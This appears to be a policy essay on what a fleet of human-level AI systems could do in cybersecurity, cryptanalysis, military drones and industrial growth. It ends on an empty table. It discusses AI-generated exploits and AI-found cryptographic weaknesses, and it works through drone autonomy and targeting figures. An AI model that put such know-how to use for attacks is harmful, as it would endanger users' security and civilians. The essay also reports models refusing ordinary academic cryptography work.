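A security fix protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, which an ordinary criminal could afford. Defenders who use AI to write fixes faster will therefore gain much less unless they also deliver them faster.

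Finding and repairing flaws one at a time also never shows that none are left. Formal verification can rule out a particular kind of flaw with a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system, so few software makers have tried it. AI systems that can write formal proofs in mathematics could do much of this work for software, and a large fleet of them could do it for many programs at once.

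Such a proof covers less than the word "verified" may suggest. A program proven never to crash with a memory error may still contain other kinds of mistake. Within its scope, though, a correct proof holds however many AI copies an attacker runs, so it removes the advantage of a larger fleet more completely than any other defence.

### The cryptography episode of December 2026

Banks, messaging services and software companies rely on public-key cryptography. It lets two computers agree on a secret key without having shared one before, and lets anyone check who signed a file. Its security depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. In September 2026, Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that nobody has proved this assumption and that AI might overturn it. A large quantum computer could break the two main older systems, RSA and elliptic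 curves, so the American standards agency NIST has issued post-quantum standards that rely on different problems.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies and the US government began private talks in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Running 100,000 chips for a month at $3 per chip-hour would cost $216 million. An intelligence agency might pay that for a secret attack, but hardly any other lawful customer would.

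The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, the New York Times reported on 3 December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) also cites a report by The Information that Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, instructed staff in the middle of November to take its models off any problem whose solution might break cryptography, since a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

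Reuters reported that Google had paused too, in November, a month after Anthropic. Its story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also describes rules the NSA was considering, including security clearances for sensitive work, limits on what customers could do, and a requirement to show the agency any significant finding first. All these accounts of the request and the pauses rely on unnamed sources.

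On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the government. The papers describe an attack that would need an enormous quantum computer, which nobody has. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, cautions that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break the systems people use.

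Two days later, the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed different discoveries, which did affect some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a weakness that nobody can exploit this year may still endanger information that must stay secret for decades.

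On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about the weaknesses, which researchers at the two companies had separately found while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not mention a pause, and defended testing models for codebreaking ability as a way to give defenders time.

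The companies did not name the affected systems either. According to Faisal's summary of the Financial Times report, two sources said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects many websites. On 7 December the New York Times identified elliptic curves as an area of concern, according to Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*. The next day the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was helping to protect the companies from espionage, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

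Anthropic also barred all its customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Grubbs reports that the company expected the new safeguards to affect fewer than six in 100,000 sessions on its Opus models. Few uses of AI have so little commercial value compared with their strategic value. Anthropic could block this work and lose almost no sales, yet the NSA wanted to see the results before anyone else.

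### Should the research have continued?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing down. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, and welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But she argues that people trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried to break it for years and failed. If they stop trying, the weaknesses remain, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so her view calls for some caution, but many cryptographers without such a stake make the same argument.

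The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. American officials feared that China might steal the companies' work, and a spy cannot steal an attack that nobody has developed. But a thief who took the AI model itself could redo the research, and the companies were still training better models. Mowshowitz estimates that a pause by the three companies would gain between a few months and a year or two. Meanwhile, defenders would know less about which systems were about to fail.

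A pause uses up more of a developer's lead when rivals are closer behind. Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, according to a Reuters source who cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. That would be about two thirds of the lead. The share would be less than a third if the lag is the six to seven months Epoch AI measured in cyber capabilities, and about a sixth if it is the 12 months Mowshowitz expects for codebreaking. The true lead may be longer than in public comparisons, because the companies made their discoveries with unreleased models.

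None of these leads would last long enough for the vulnerable systems to be replaced. An executive order from June gives American agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. Even a two-year pause would end well before that. But attacks found now can still influence what people install. Green wrote in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was already changing its standards (quoted in Willison, 2026).

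Goldwasser is therefore probably right that the research should continue, but it is unclear who should do it. A small, well-guarded team could keep looking for weaknesses while limiting the risk of theft, which is close to what the NSA reportedly requested for any further work. But an agency whose job includes breaking codes has an interest in keeping some findings secret, and outsiders couldn't check a closed team's decisions. Wider restrictions also make it harder to fix vulnerable systems. Grubbs points out that engineers need the same AI models to identify these systems and design replacements, and has heard from colleagues that the models now refuse to help with their ordinary academic work.

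### Do attackers or defenders gain more from a large fleet?

An attacker needs only one way in that the defender has failed to close. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each.

| Flaws left after repairs | Attacker's chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 1 | 10% |

A defender who does most of the work, repairing 90 of the flaws, is still more likely than not to suffer a break-in. On these numbers, AI does little for defenders until they have enough AI systems to find almost every flaw, at which point it helps them a great deal.

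The table also assumes that the attacker is as likely to find the remaining flaws as the ones the defender repaired. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first will leave far fewer for the attacker to find. Defenders also usually have the full source code and can lawfully search it with the best models available. A head start of six months could then matter more than having twice as many copies.

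Defenders therefore stand to gain more in software that its makers can update within weeks, such as browsers and cloud services. The companies that run the largest cloud services also have much of the world's AI computing power, so they could search their own code for flaws on a scale few attackers could match. Attackers will probably gain more for some years in systems that owners rarely update, such as hospital equipment and factory controls. They also have the advantage with encrypted messages they have already recorded, because later repairs can't protect those.

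Spying is also easier to start than repairing software. An intelligence agency can assign a few thousand copies of an AI to one target without asking anyone outside the government. A company that finds 10,000 flaws in free software has to persuade the maintainers, many of them volunteers, to review and accept the repairs. If each review takes an hour, that is about five years of full-time work for one person.

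## What would armed forces use the systems for?

Codebreaking needs only a computer, but most military work ends with something physical, such as a weapon hitting a target or a lorry reaching a unit. AI can help with that work mainly by controlling drones, planning operations and managing battles, analysing intelligence, and helping to design and supply equipment. Only some of these jobs need human-level AI, and a cheap drone cannot carry the computers that would run it.

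| Use | Does it need human-level AI? | Where the system would run |
|---|---|---|
| Control of drones | No for flying a route or following a target, perhaps for choosing targets in an unfamiliar place | Mostly on the drone |
| Planning and battle management | Yes for drafting and revising whole plans, no for routine calculations | Data centres and headquarters |
| Intelligence analysis | Yes for weighing conflicting reports, no for spotting vehicles in images | Secure data centres, with some sorting near the sensors |
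| Design and supply | Yes for most of it | Data centres |

Drone control needs the least intelligence of the four uses. Once an operator has picked out a tank on the screen, a small image-recognition program with no language ability can keep the drone pointed at it.

Military planning is desk work in which staff officers decide which unit moves where, when its fuel arrives, and what to do if the enemy has blown up a bridge. Battle management is similar work done during the fighting, when officers have minutes to decide. Ordinary software can already match 50 drones to 50 targets. A human-level system could also read the commander's orders, notice that two of them conflict, and draft a new plan before the situation changed again.

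Armies already use narrower software for intelligence. The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and detects objects in it, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office. In Ukraine, information flowed through dozens of systems that often could not share it quickly, so commanders waited hours or days to act. Software from Palantir, an American data company, puts satellite, drone and other data in one place and shows a section of the front in almost real time, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). A human-level system could also check how reliable the reports are, for instance by working out whether three sightings of a convoy all came from one mistaken source.

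Design and supply covers the work of engineers, buyers and supply officers, most of which happens at a computer. They rewrite a drone's guidance program, find a second maker for a scarce motor, or work out how many batteries a brigade will need next week.

### Why a small drone can't carry the best models

A hypothetical attack quadcopter with a 180 watt-hour battery that needs 600 watts to fly can stay up for 18 minutes. A 15-watt computer, enough to run an image-recognition program, would shorten the flight by about half a minute. One Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700 watts, which would cut the flight to about 8 minutes even if the chip and its cooling weighed nothing. The chip would also turn all 700 watts into heat, and the motors would need more power to carry the fans and metal fins that remove it.

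Memory is as much of a problem as power, because a language model reads its parameters from memory again for every token it writes. A model that uses 30 billion parameters per token and stores each in half a byte has to read 15 gigabytes per token. A small onboard computer that reads 100 gigabytes a second could produce about 7 tokens a second, but one worker-equivalent needs about 100. The full model may also be many times larger than the part it uses for any one token, in which case it would not fit in the drone's memory.

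Attacks also happen too fast for long reasoning. A drone flying at 40 metres a second covers its last 400 metres in 10 seconds. In that time, a camera takes about 300 pictures, and a simple program can correct the course after each one. A language model running at 100 tokens a second could generate only about 750 words.

Larger drones, such as uncrewed jets and ships, can carry several powerful chips, but armed forces can afford far fewer of these drones and will be less willing to lose them.

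The other possibility is to leave the model on the ground and connect it to the drone by radio. An AI pilot in a data centre could then replace a human one whenever the link is good, but jamming that stops the human pilot would stop the AI pilot too. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and the enemy can trace it. Long distances also add delay. If video and commands both travel through a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, the round trip takes about half a second, and the drone has moved 20 metres before the pilot's correction arrives. Low satellites and ground relays are much quicker, but the enemy can jam or destroy those too.

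### How autonomous are the drones in current wars?

Both sides in Ukraine put AI on their drones mainly because of jamming. According to the newsletter Trench Art, Ukraine began using AI targeting on a large scale in 2025 for its short-range attack quadcopters and in 2026 for its longer-range fixed-wing drones. In *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, Litnarovych describes machine vision taking over from the pilot for the final several hundred metres, when the drone is close to the ground and the pilot is most likely to lose the signal.

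Even this limited autonomy seems to have made a large difference. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote that drones with AI guidance could often hit a target in one or two attempts instead of eight or nine. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the same work showed a three- or fourfold rise in the odds of a hit. Bondar's figures imply a larger gain, from about 12 per cent of drones hitting their target to about 67 per cent, or nearly sixfold. The higher figure probably applies to favourable conditions.

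A threefold gain would still be remarkable. If 12 per cent of drones hit their targets, an army that launches 1,000 gets 120 hits. Tripling the hit rate would give it 360, as many as it would get from 3,000 of the old drones. The program that does this is small enough to run on a module that costs about $50.

Some units have instead dealt with jamming by using fibre-optic drones. These unwind a thin cable behind them, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot can stay in control until impact. By September 2026, they made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard was using, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). The Guard has apparently solved most of its jamming problem without replacing its pilots.

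People still made most of the important decisions for the drones that analysts studied in 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described Russia's Tyuvik drones, which navigate by comparing camera images with a stored map. They could strike without satellite navigation or contact with a pilot, but an operator had chosen the target beforehand. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard used the phrase "task-level autonomy" for functions such as tracking, help with navigation and guidance in the final approach.

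On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had selected its target itself, according to *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian news outlet LB.ua. The article also reports that Ukraine's Bumblebee drones, from a company founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, can recognise a target from a stored library, lock on to it and attack with or without a pilot. The drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, cited in the Australian defence publication The Strategist, says that Russia already makes extensive use of new versions of its Molniya and Geran drones. These recognise targets with onboard AI and pass signals to one another, which makes them harder to jam.

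This evidence does not show how often a computer chooses the target. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September that drones accounted for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. But that figure covers all drones, including those that a pilot steered all the way to the target, and no public count separates these from the rest. There is even less evidence about China, which has not fought a major war since 1979. Outsiders know about its newest drones mainly from exercises and displays, where nobody is seriously trying to jam them or shoot them down.

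### What could a fleet in data centres add?

A human-level system is much too large for a cheap drone, but it could write the small program that the drone carries. The system could study recordings of failed attacks, work out how the enemy's new jammer behaves, and change the guidance to counter it. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, a Pentagon budget official, told reporters in April that drones were now evolving within weeks instead of the years usual for military equipment. At that pace, how quickly a force can redesign its drones affects how many of them hit their targets.

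Suppose the enemy introduces a new countermeasure every 12 weeks, and each one cuts a drone's hit rate from 40 per cent to 10 per cent until the units receive a fix. If the fix takes engineers four weeks of computer work and another two weeks to test and distribute, the drones work properly half the time and their average hit rate is 25 per cent. If AI makes the computer work almost instant, the delay falls to two weeks and the average rises to 35 per cent. The army then gets 40 per cent more hits from the same number of drones. More AI labour can't improve on that until somebody finds a quicker way to test and distribute the fix.

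Coordination also suits a data centre better than piloting does. An instruction to search a wood and then return takes a few hundred bytes and is usually still useful if it arrives several seconds late. Live video needs millions of bits a second and is of little use to a pilot if it lags. A planner far from the front can therefore direct a large group of drones over a poor connection, provided each one can fly and finish its attack by itself when the connection fails.

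Planning and analysis would take up little of a large fleet. If 50 headquarters each used 1,000 copies for this work, they would use 50,000, or 1 per cent of a fleet of 5 million copies. This would take few copies away from other uses, which is a strong argument for starting early. Giving every drone its own AI pilot in a data centre would take many more copies. An army that wanted 500,000 drones in the air at once would need a tenth of the fleet, along with half a million reliable radio links.

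### The seven American projects

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy built around seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single leader, reports progress monthly, and had six months to give its first demonstration.

| Project | Stated aim | Closest of the four uses |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Discover, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI | Control of drones |
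| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for decisions from campaign planning to individual strikes | Planning and battle management |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations and connect them to development and operations | Planning, with some design |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Intelligence and design |
| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | Probably planning |
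| GenAI.mil | Give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff | All except drone control |
| Enterprise Agents | Develop agents for administrative work | Supply and administration |

Only Swarm Forge is mainly about drones, and the strategy's wording would allow it to cover other weapons. A unit called Task Force Easy leads its work on getting drones to cooperate using their onboard computers, according to Vincent (2026), *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*. The department lists Project Grant under intelligence, but the public description is too vague to show what the system would do.

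Open Arsenal comes closest to the redesign work described above. Its promise of weapons within hours is believable for software, such as a change to a jammer or a guidance program, but not for a new missile, which needs parts, explosives and test flights.

GenAI.mil could use far more computing power than the other military uses. If each of the department's three million staff had a human-level assistant for eight hours a day, and the work could be spread evenly around the clock, it would need a million copies running at once, a fifth of a fleet of 5 million. They would mostly handle the same kinds of documents and emails that civilian customers want.

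The strategy calls for more computing power "from datacenters to the edge", meaning equipment at or near the front. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46 billion for AI infrastructure, including a central facility for training models, regional centres beside the main military commands, and smaller computers in containers that can move with the troops. Unlike a small drone, a container has enough power and cooling to run a large model, so it could do so a few kilometres from the fighting and keep working if the enemy cut the long-distance links. At $3 per chip-hour, $46 billion would rent about 1.75 million H100-class chips for a year, roughly as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The seven projects would get an additional $500 million.

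### Where the drone money would go

The same budget document requests $53.6 billion for a programme called Drone Dominance and divides it into five parts.

| Part | Request ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying drones and encouraging industry to make more | 16.85 | 31% |
| Defence against enemy drones | 14.40 | 27% |
| Supplying autonomous forces under attack | 13.53 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.50 | 8% |
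| Training, personnel and exercises | 4.32 | 8% |

Collaborative autonomy is the software, interfaces and testing that let drones work together and follow a general instruction. It would get one-twelfth of the money. The three largest parts, which pay mostly for drones, interceptors, supply sites and containers, would get five-sixths.

The split reflects the costs of hardware and software rather than their importance, since an army has to pay for every drone but can copy a finished program onto a million drones for almost nothing. The $4.5 billion for software is also more than Anthropic spent on research compute in the whole of 2025, although the department could spread the money over several years. The split does suggest that the department doesn't expect better software to make up for a shortage of drones.

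The planned quantities are a better guide to the bottleneck. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that on 14 October Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems this year and millions in the years to come. The full $16.85 billion would buy about 3.4 million drones at $5,000 each, or fewer than 340,000 at $50,000 each. The money also has to cover boats, submarines and ground vehicles, so the department can reach millions of drones only if most of them are very cheap, and drones that cheap carry very small computers.

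At the same event, Hegseth asked for about $50 billion to expand autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion and notes that the budget request does not show the two to be the same money. But they may well overlap, because Hegseth wanted the $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority, and the department had requested the $53.6 billion the same way. Adding them together could count much of the money twice.

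The spending increase is also less steep than it first appears. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which runs the programme, would go from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year, a rise of 24,070 per cent. But the new sum combines drone work from across the department. The military news site Task & Purpose reports that the office would also have up to five years to spend it, which comes to about $11 billion a year. In fiscal 2026 the Pentagon had already requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The increase is still real, because the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) also contains $20.6 billion for other uncrewed systems, from attack drones to a refuelling aircraft.

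Congress may never approve most of the $53.6 billion. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that the $350 billion reconciliation bill meant to contain it was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate's ordinary spending bill has only $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The Pentagon could still move money from other weapons. In June its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, asked how many "exquisite" systems the department was willing to give up for cheap autonomous ones, as Freedberg (2026) reports in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*.

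### Would autonomous forces be decisive?

One argument for using the systems to fly attack drones is that the number of trained pilots limits how many drones an army can send at once. A pilot usually flies one at a time, so an army with 50 pilots in an area can attack with about 50 drones. If a base can shoot down 40 drones during an attack, 10 get through. An army whose drones fly themselves could send 500 at once, and 460 would get through. The attacker would lose no soldiers, and the defender might lose equipment worth far more than the drones. Benjamin Jensen, a specialist in future war at CSIS, told Task & Purpose that drones costing $100,000 were destroying radars worth millions.

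Speed makes the advantage larger. Can Kasapoğlu of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, argues that drones, data and human command in Ukraine have combined into a battle "fought at machine speed", in which small formations can do more than before. A human-level planner could speed up the slower steps, such as deciding what to attack and arranging supplies. If one side reacts within minutes and the other takes hours, the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

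The obvious difficulty is building the 500 drones. After more than four years of full-scale war, Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The US Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* raises concerns about "persistent constraints" in the American defence industry and stocks of munitions that are too small. AI engineers could reduce the number of parts in a drone or find substitutes for scarce ones, but they can't make motors, batteries or explosives without factories.

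Defences also improve. By late September Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). At that rate, Russia has to launch about 220 to get 100 through, and at 80 per cent it would need to launch 500. President Zelensky said that Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, so Russia apparently intends to overcome the defences by building more drones. The American request for $14.4 billion to stop enemy drones, nearly as much as it would spend on buying its own, suggests that the Pentagon also expects defences to stop at least some attacks.

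A defender can use autonomy too. Interceptor drones that fly themselves would remove the limit of 40 in the example above. Whichever side gains an advantage may not keep it for long, because the basic technology is widespread. The Australian Army Research Centre counts 118 countries with armed drones, up from three in 2010. Its figure for 2024 was only "more than 40", so the counts may use different definitions, but the number has clearly risen. An army would be more likely to keep an advantage that is harder to copy than a drone, such as a large fleet of AI engineers or a factory that can change its designs every week.

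Reliability is a more serious problem for autonomous targeting than the hit rates suggest. Suppose a recognition program mistakes only one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. If it searches a district with 20,000 civilian vehicles and 10 military ones, it will pick out about 20 civilian vehicles and at most 10 real targets, so about two thirds of its attacks would be mistakes. A pilot who identifies the vehicle first avoids most of this problem, which is why autonomous guidance over the last few hundred metres works so much better than sending drones to find their own targets. Drones with the same software also tend to make the same mistakes, so a decoy that fools one may fool hundreds.

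Human-level AI could reduce such errors by considering where a vehicle has been and what is around it, but it would have to run in a data centre or a container, so the drone would need the communications link that autonomy was supposed to make unnecessary. An army may therefore have to choose between a drone that works under jamming and one that uses the best available judgement. The American strategy tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

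Military organisations may also take a long time to use what they buy. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* traces the country's progress largely to grassroots projects before 2022, and describes a later focus on immediate battlefield problems without a coherent strategy. That helped units to adopt new tools quickly, but it would be a poor way to build a system in which thousands of drones cooperate. The American forces have a strategy but struggle to adapt new technology as fast as their enemies. "We're slower, less effective," said Colonel Michael Penn, the commander of Task Force Easy. To speed up adoption, the January strategy requires the latest AI models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. But a new model is of little use to a unit that has not trained with it, or whose drones cannot accept its instructions.

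On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would both buy and use drones (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He argued that the war in Ukraine showed the need for a system built to adapt, and that no single type of drone wins wars. If he is right, copies of a human-level AI would be most useful working beside the command's engineers and buyers.

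The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The team preparing it has until 7 January to send the president its choice of commander, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A permanent command needs new legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Money may not speed up the work much. Almost a year after Congress passed its previous reconciliation law, the government had committed only half of that law's defence funds, and the drones the command will manage change every few weeks.

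## How quickly could the systems expand factories and robot production?

Most things that AI engineers might design, from drones to the chips the AIs run on, still have to be manufactured. More output takes more factories, and more factories have always needed more workers. If AI-directed robots could do every job in a factory, including building more robots and new factories, the supply of workers would no longer limit production. Physical production could then grow very fast, which is called an industrial explosion.

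The expansion of factories and robot production resembles the software feedback loop but runs more slowly, because a better robot design improves only the robots built after it. An owner who assigns AI copies to industry therefore waits longer for the benefit than one who assigns them to software.

### From headsets to robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth into three stages. AI systems first direct human workers, and then robots take over the physical work and build more robots. In the last stage, machines too small to see do much of the building. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough, and several of its numbers are guesses.

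AI systems could direct human workers without any new hardware. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI system could watch each of them and explain the next step. It could also compare thousands of workers to find faster methods, or change the plan for a whole building site when one delivery is late. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that directing workers this way could raise physical output about tenfold.

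| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | The top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | A guess about how many office workers would switch |

These multiply to 12, rounded to 10. Studies have measured the gaps between average and best, but nobody has shown that coaching can close them.

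A factor of ten is probably too high. The top firms do well partly because they have better workers, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of that advantage twice. Doubling the number of workers without adding machines would also raise output by only about 50%, on Erdil and Barnett's figures. If the top firms' advantage already includes the gain from better workers, the total falls to 3 × 1.5, or 4.5.

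Coaching would also use many AI copies. A fleet of 5 million running around the clock could constantly coach about 15 million people working eight-hour shifts, a small part of the world's manual workforce. An owner would therefore have to start with the most valuable jobs, such as installing equipment in chip factories.

Once people work about as efficiently as they can, further growth requires robots. One factory would make motors, another gears, and another the machine tools for both, until the factories together could make everything they contain, though no single robot would copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because existing equipment fits human bodies.

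The last stage relies on small things being quicker to build. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use the fruit flies and rats as a rough guide to how fast self-copying machines might eventually double. Nobody has built such machines, so this stage should have little influence on how an owner uses its first fleet.

### How long would the first doubling take?

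The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate, by two methods, that the number of robots able to do all physical work could double in about a year.

One way to estimate how quickly factories could expand is to compare the value they produce with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022 American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and equipment it used. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive, which would shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

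The other way is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would work three times as many hours, and if it also matched the best workers, it would do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months.

That estimate is too short, because today's robot prices include only a small part of the cost of the factory. A company normally spreads that cost over about ten years, but to double production in one year it has to pay for the whole factory out of one year's output. Building factories in weeks would also be extremely expensive. For these reasons, Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it, assuming that human design and management make up half the cost of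 a robot and that AI would do this work almost for free.

The estimate depends on guesses about AI's effect on productivity, the speed of the robots and how much of their price comes from human desk work. The wage calculation is also weak because wages would fall if millions of robots competed for the same work. Davidson and Hadshar conclude in their appendix that the likely order of magnitude is "a few years", so one year is towards the fast end of their range.

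The difference between one year and two matters a great deal. Suppose the world has 100,000 robots that can do any manual job.

| Year | Robots, doubling every year | Robots, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 million | 400,000 |
| 6 | 6.4 million | 800,000 |
| 8 | 25.6 million | 1.6 million |
| 10 | 102.4 million | 3.2 million |

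If the number of robots doubles every year, it passes 100 million in ten years. If each robot does three people's shifts, together they do the work of about 300 million people. If the number doubles every two years instead, the robots do the work of about 10 million people after ten years, and it takes another ten years for their number to pass 100 million.

Assuming a constant doubling time may be too cautious, since products usually get cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from studies of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, the number of robots would pass 100 million in about five and a half years with an initial doubling time of one year, or about eleven years with an initial doubling time of two.

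### The calculation from input-output tables

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machinery smelters buy, and who buys the aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel America would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

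The tables can also show how fast an economy could grow if it made its own workers. For example, an economy might have 100 machines that make only steel and more machines. In a year, each machine can either make two tonnes of steel or turn two tonnes into a new machine. Growth is fastest with 50 machines on each job, which adds 50 machines in the first year and doubles the stock in about 1.7 years. If half the machines make consumer goods instead, only 25 new machines are added in the first year, and doubling takes 3.1 years.

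In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how quickly output could grow if robots and chips replaced human labour. He uses 2017 tables covering 402 American industries. In this calculation, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years if factories take a realistic time to build. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips hardly changes the result, because they are such a small part of total output.

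An automated economy grows so much faster than today's because it can reinvest far more of its output. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would achieve little without people available to work in them, but robots can do that work. Binder's result requires no new inventions beyond AI that can run existing machines, and more copies of those machines.

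But the economy would start more slowly than that. Binder also models what would happen if human-level AI arrived now, when few capable robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in two more, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

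### What wars and factories suggest

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, uses industrial history to estimate how fast factories could increase robot production if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work. It assumes that people still run the factories, and mostly sets aside robots that build robots.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Doubling time after a surge in demand |
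|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | No estimate, because the trend is unreliable |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 5 to 8 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years | 10 to 16 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 10 to 16 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 10 to 16 months |

The last column comes from reference classes, which are past cases similar enough to serve as a guide. Denain and Rivière compared annual growth in the production of complex products before and after a shock, usually a war.

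| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
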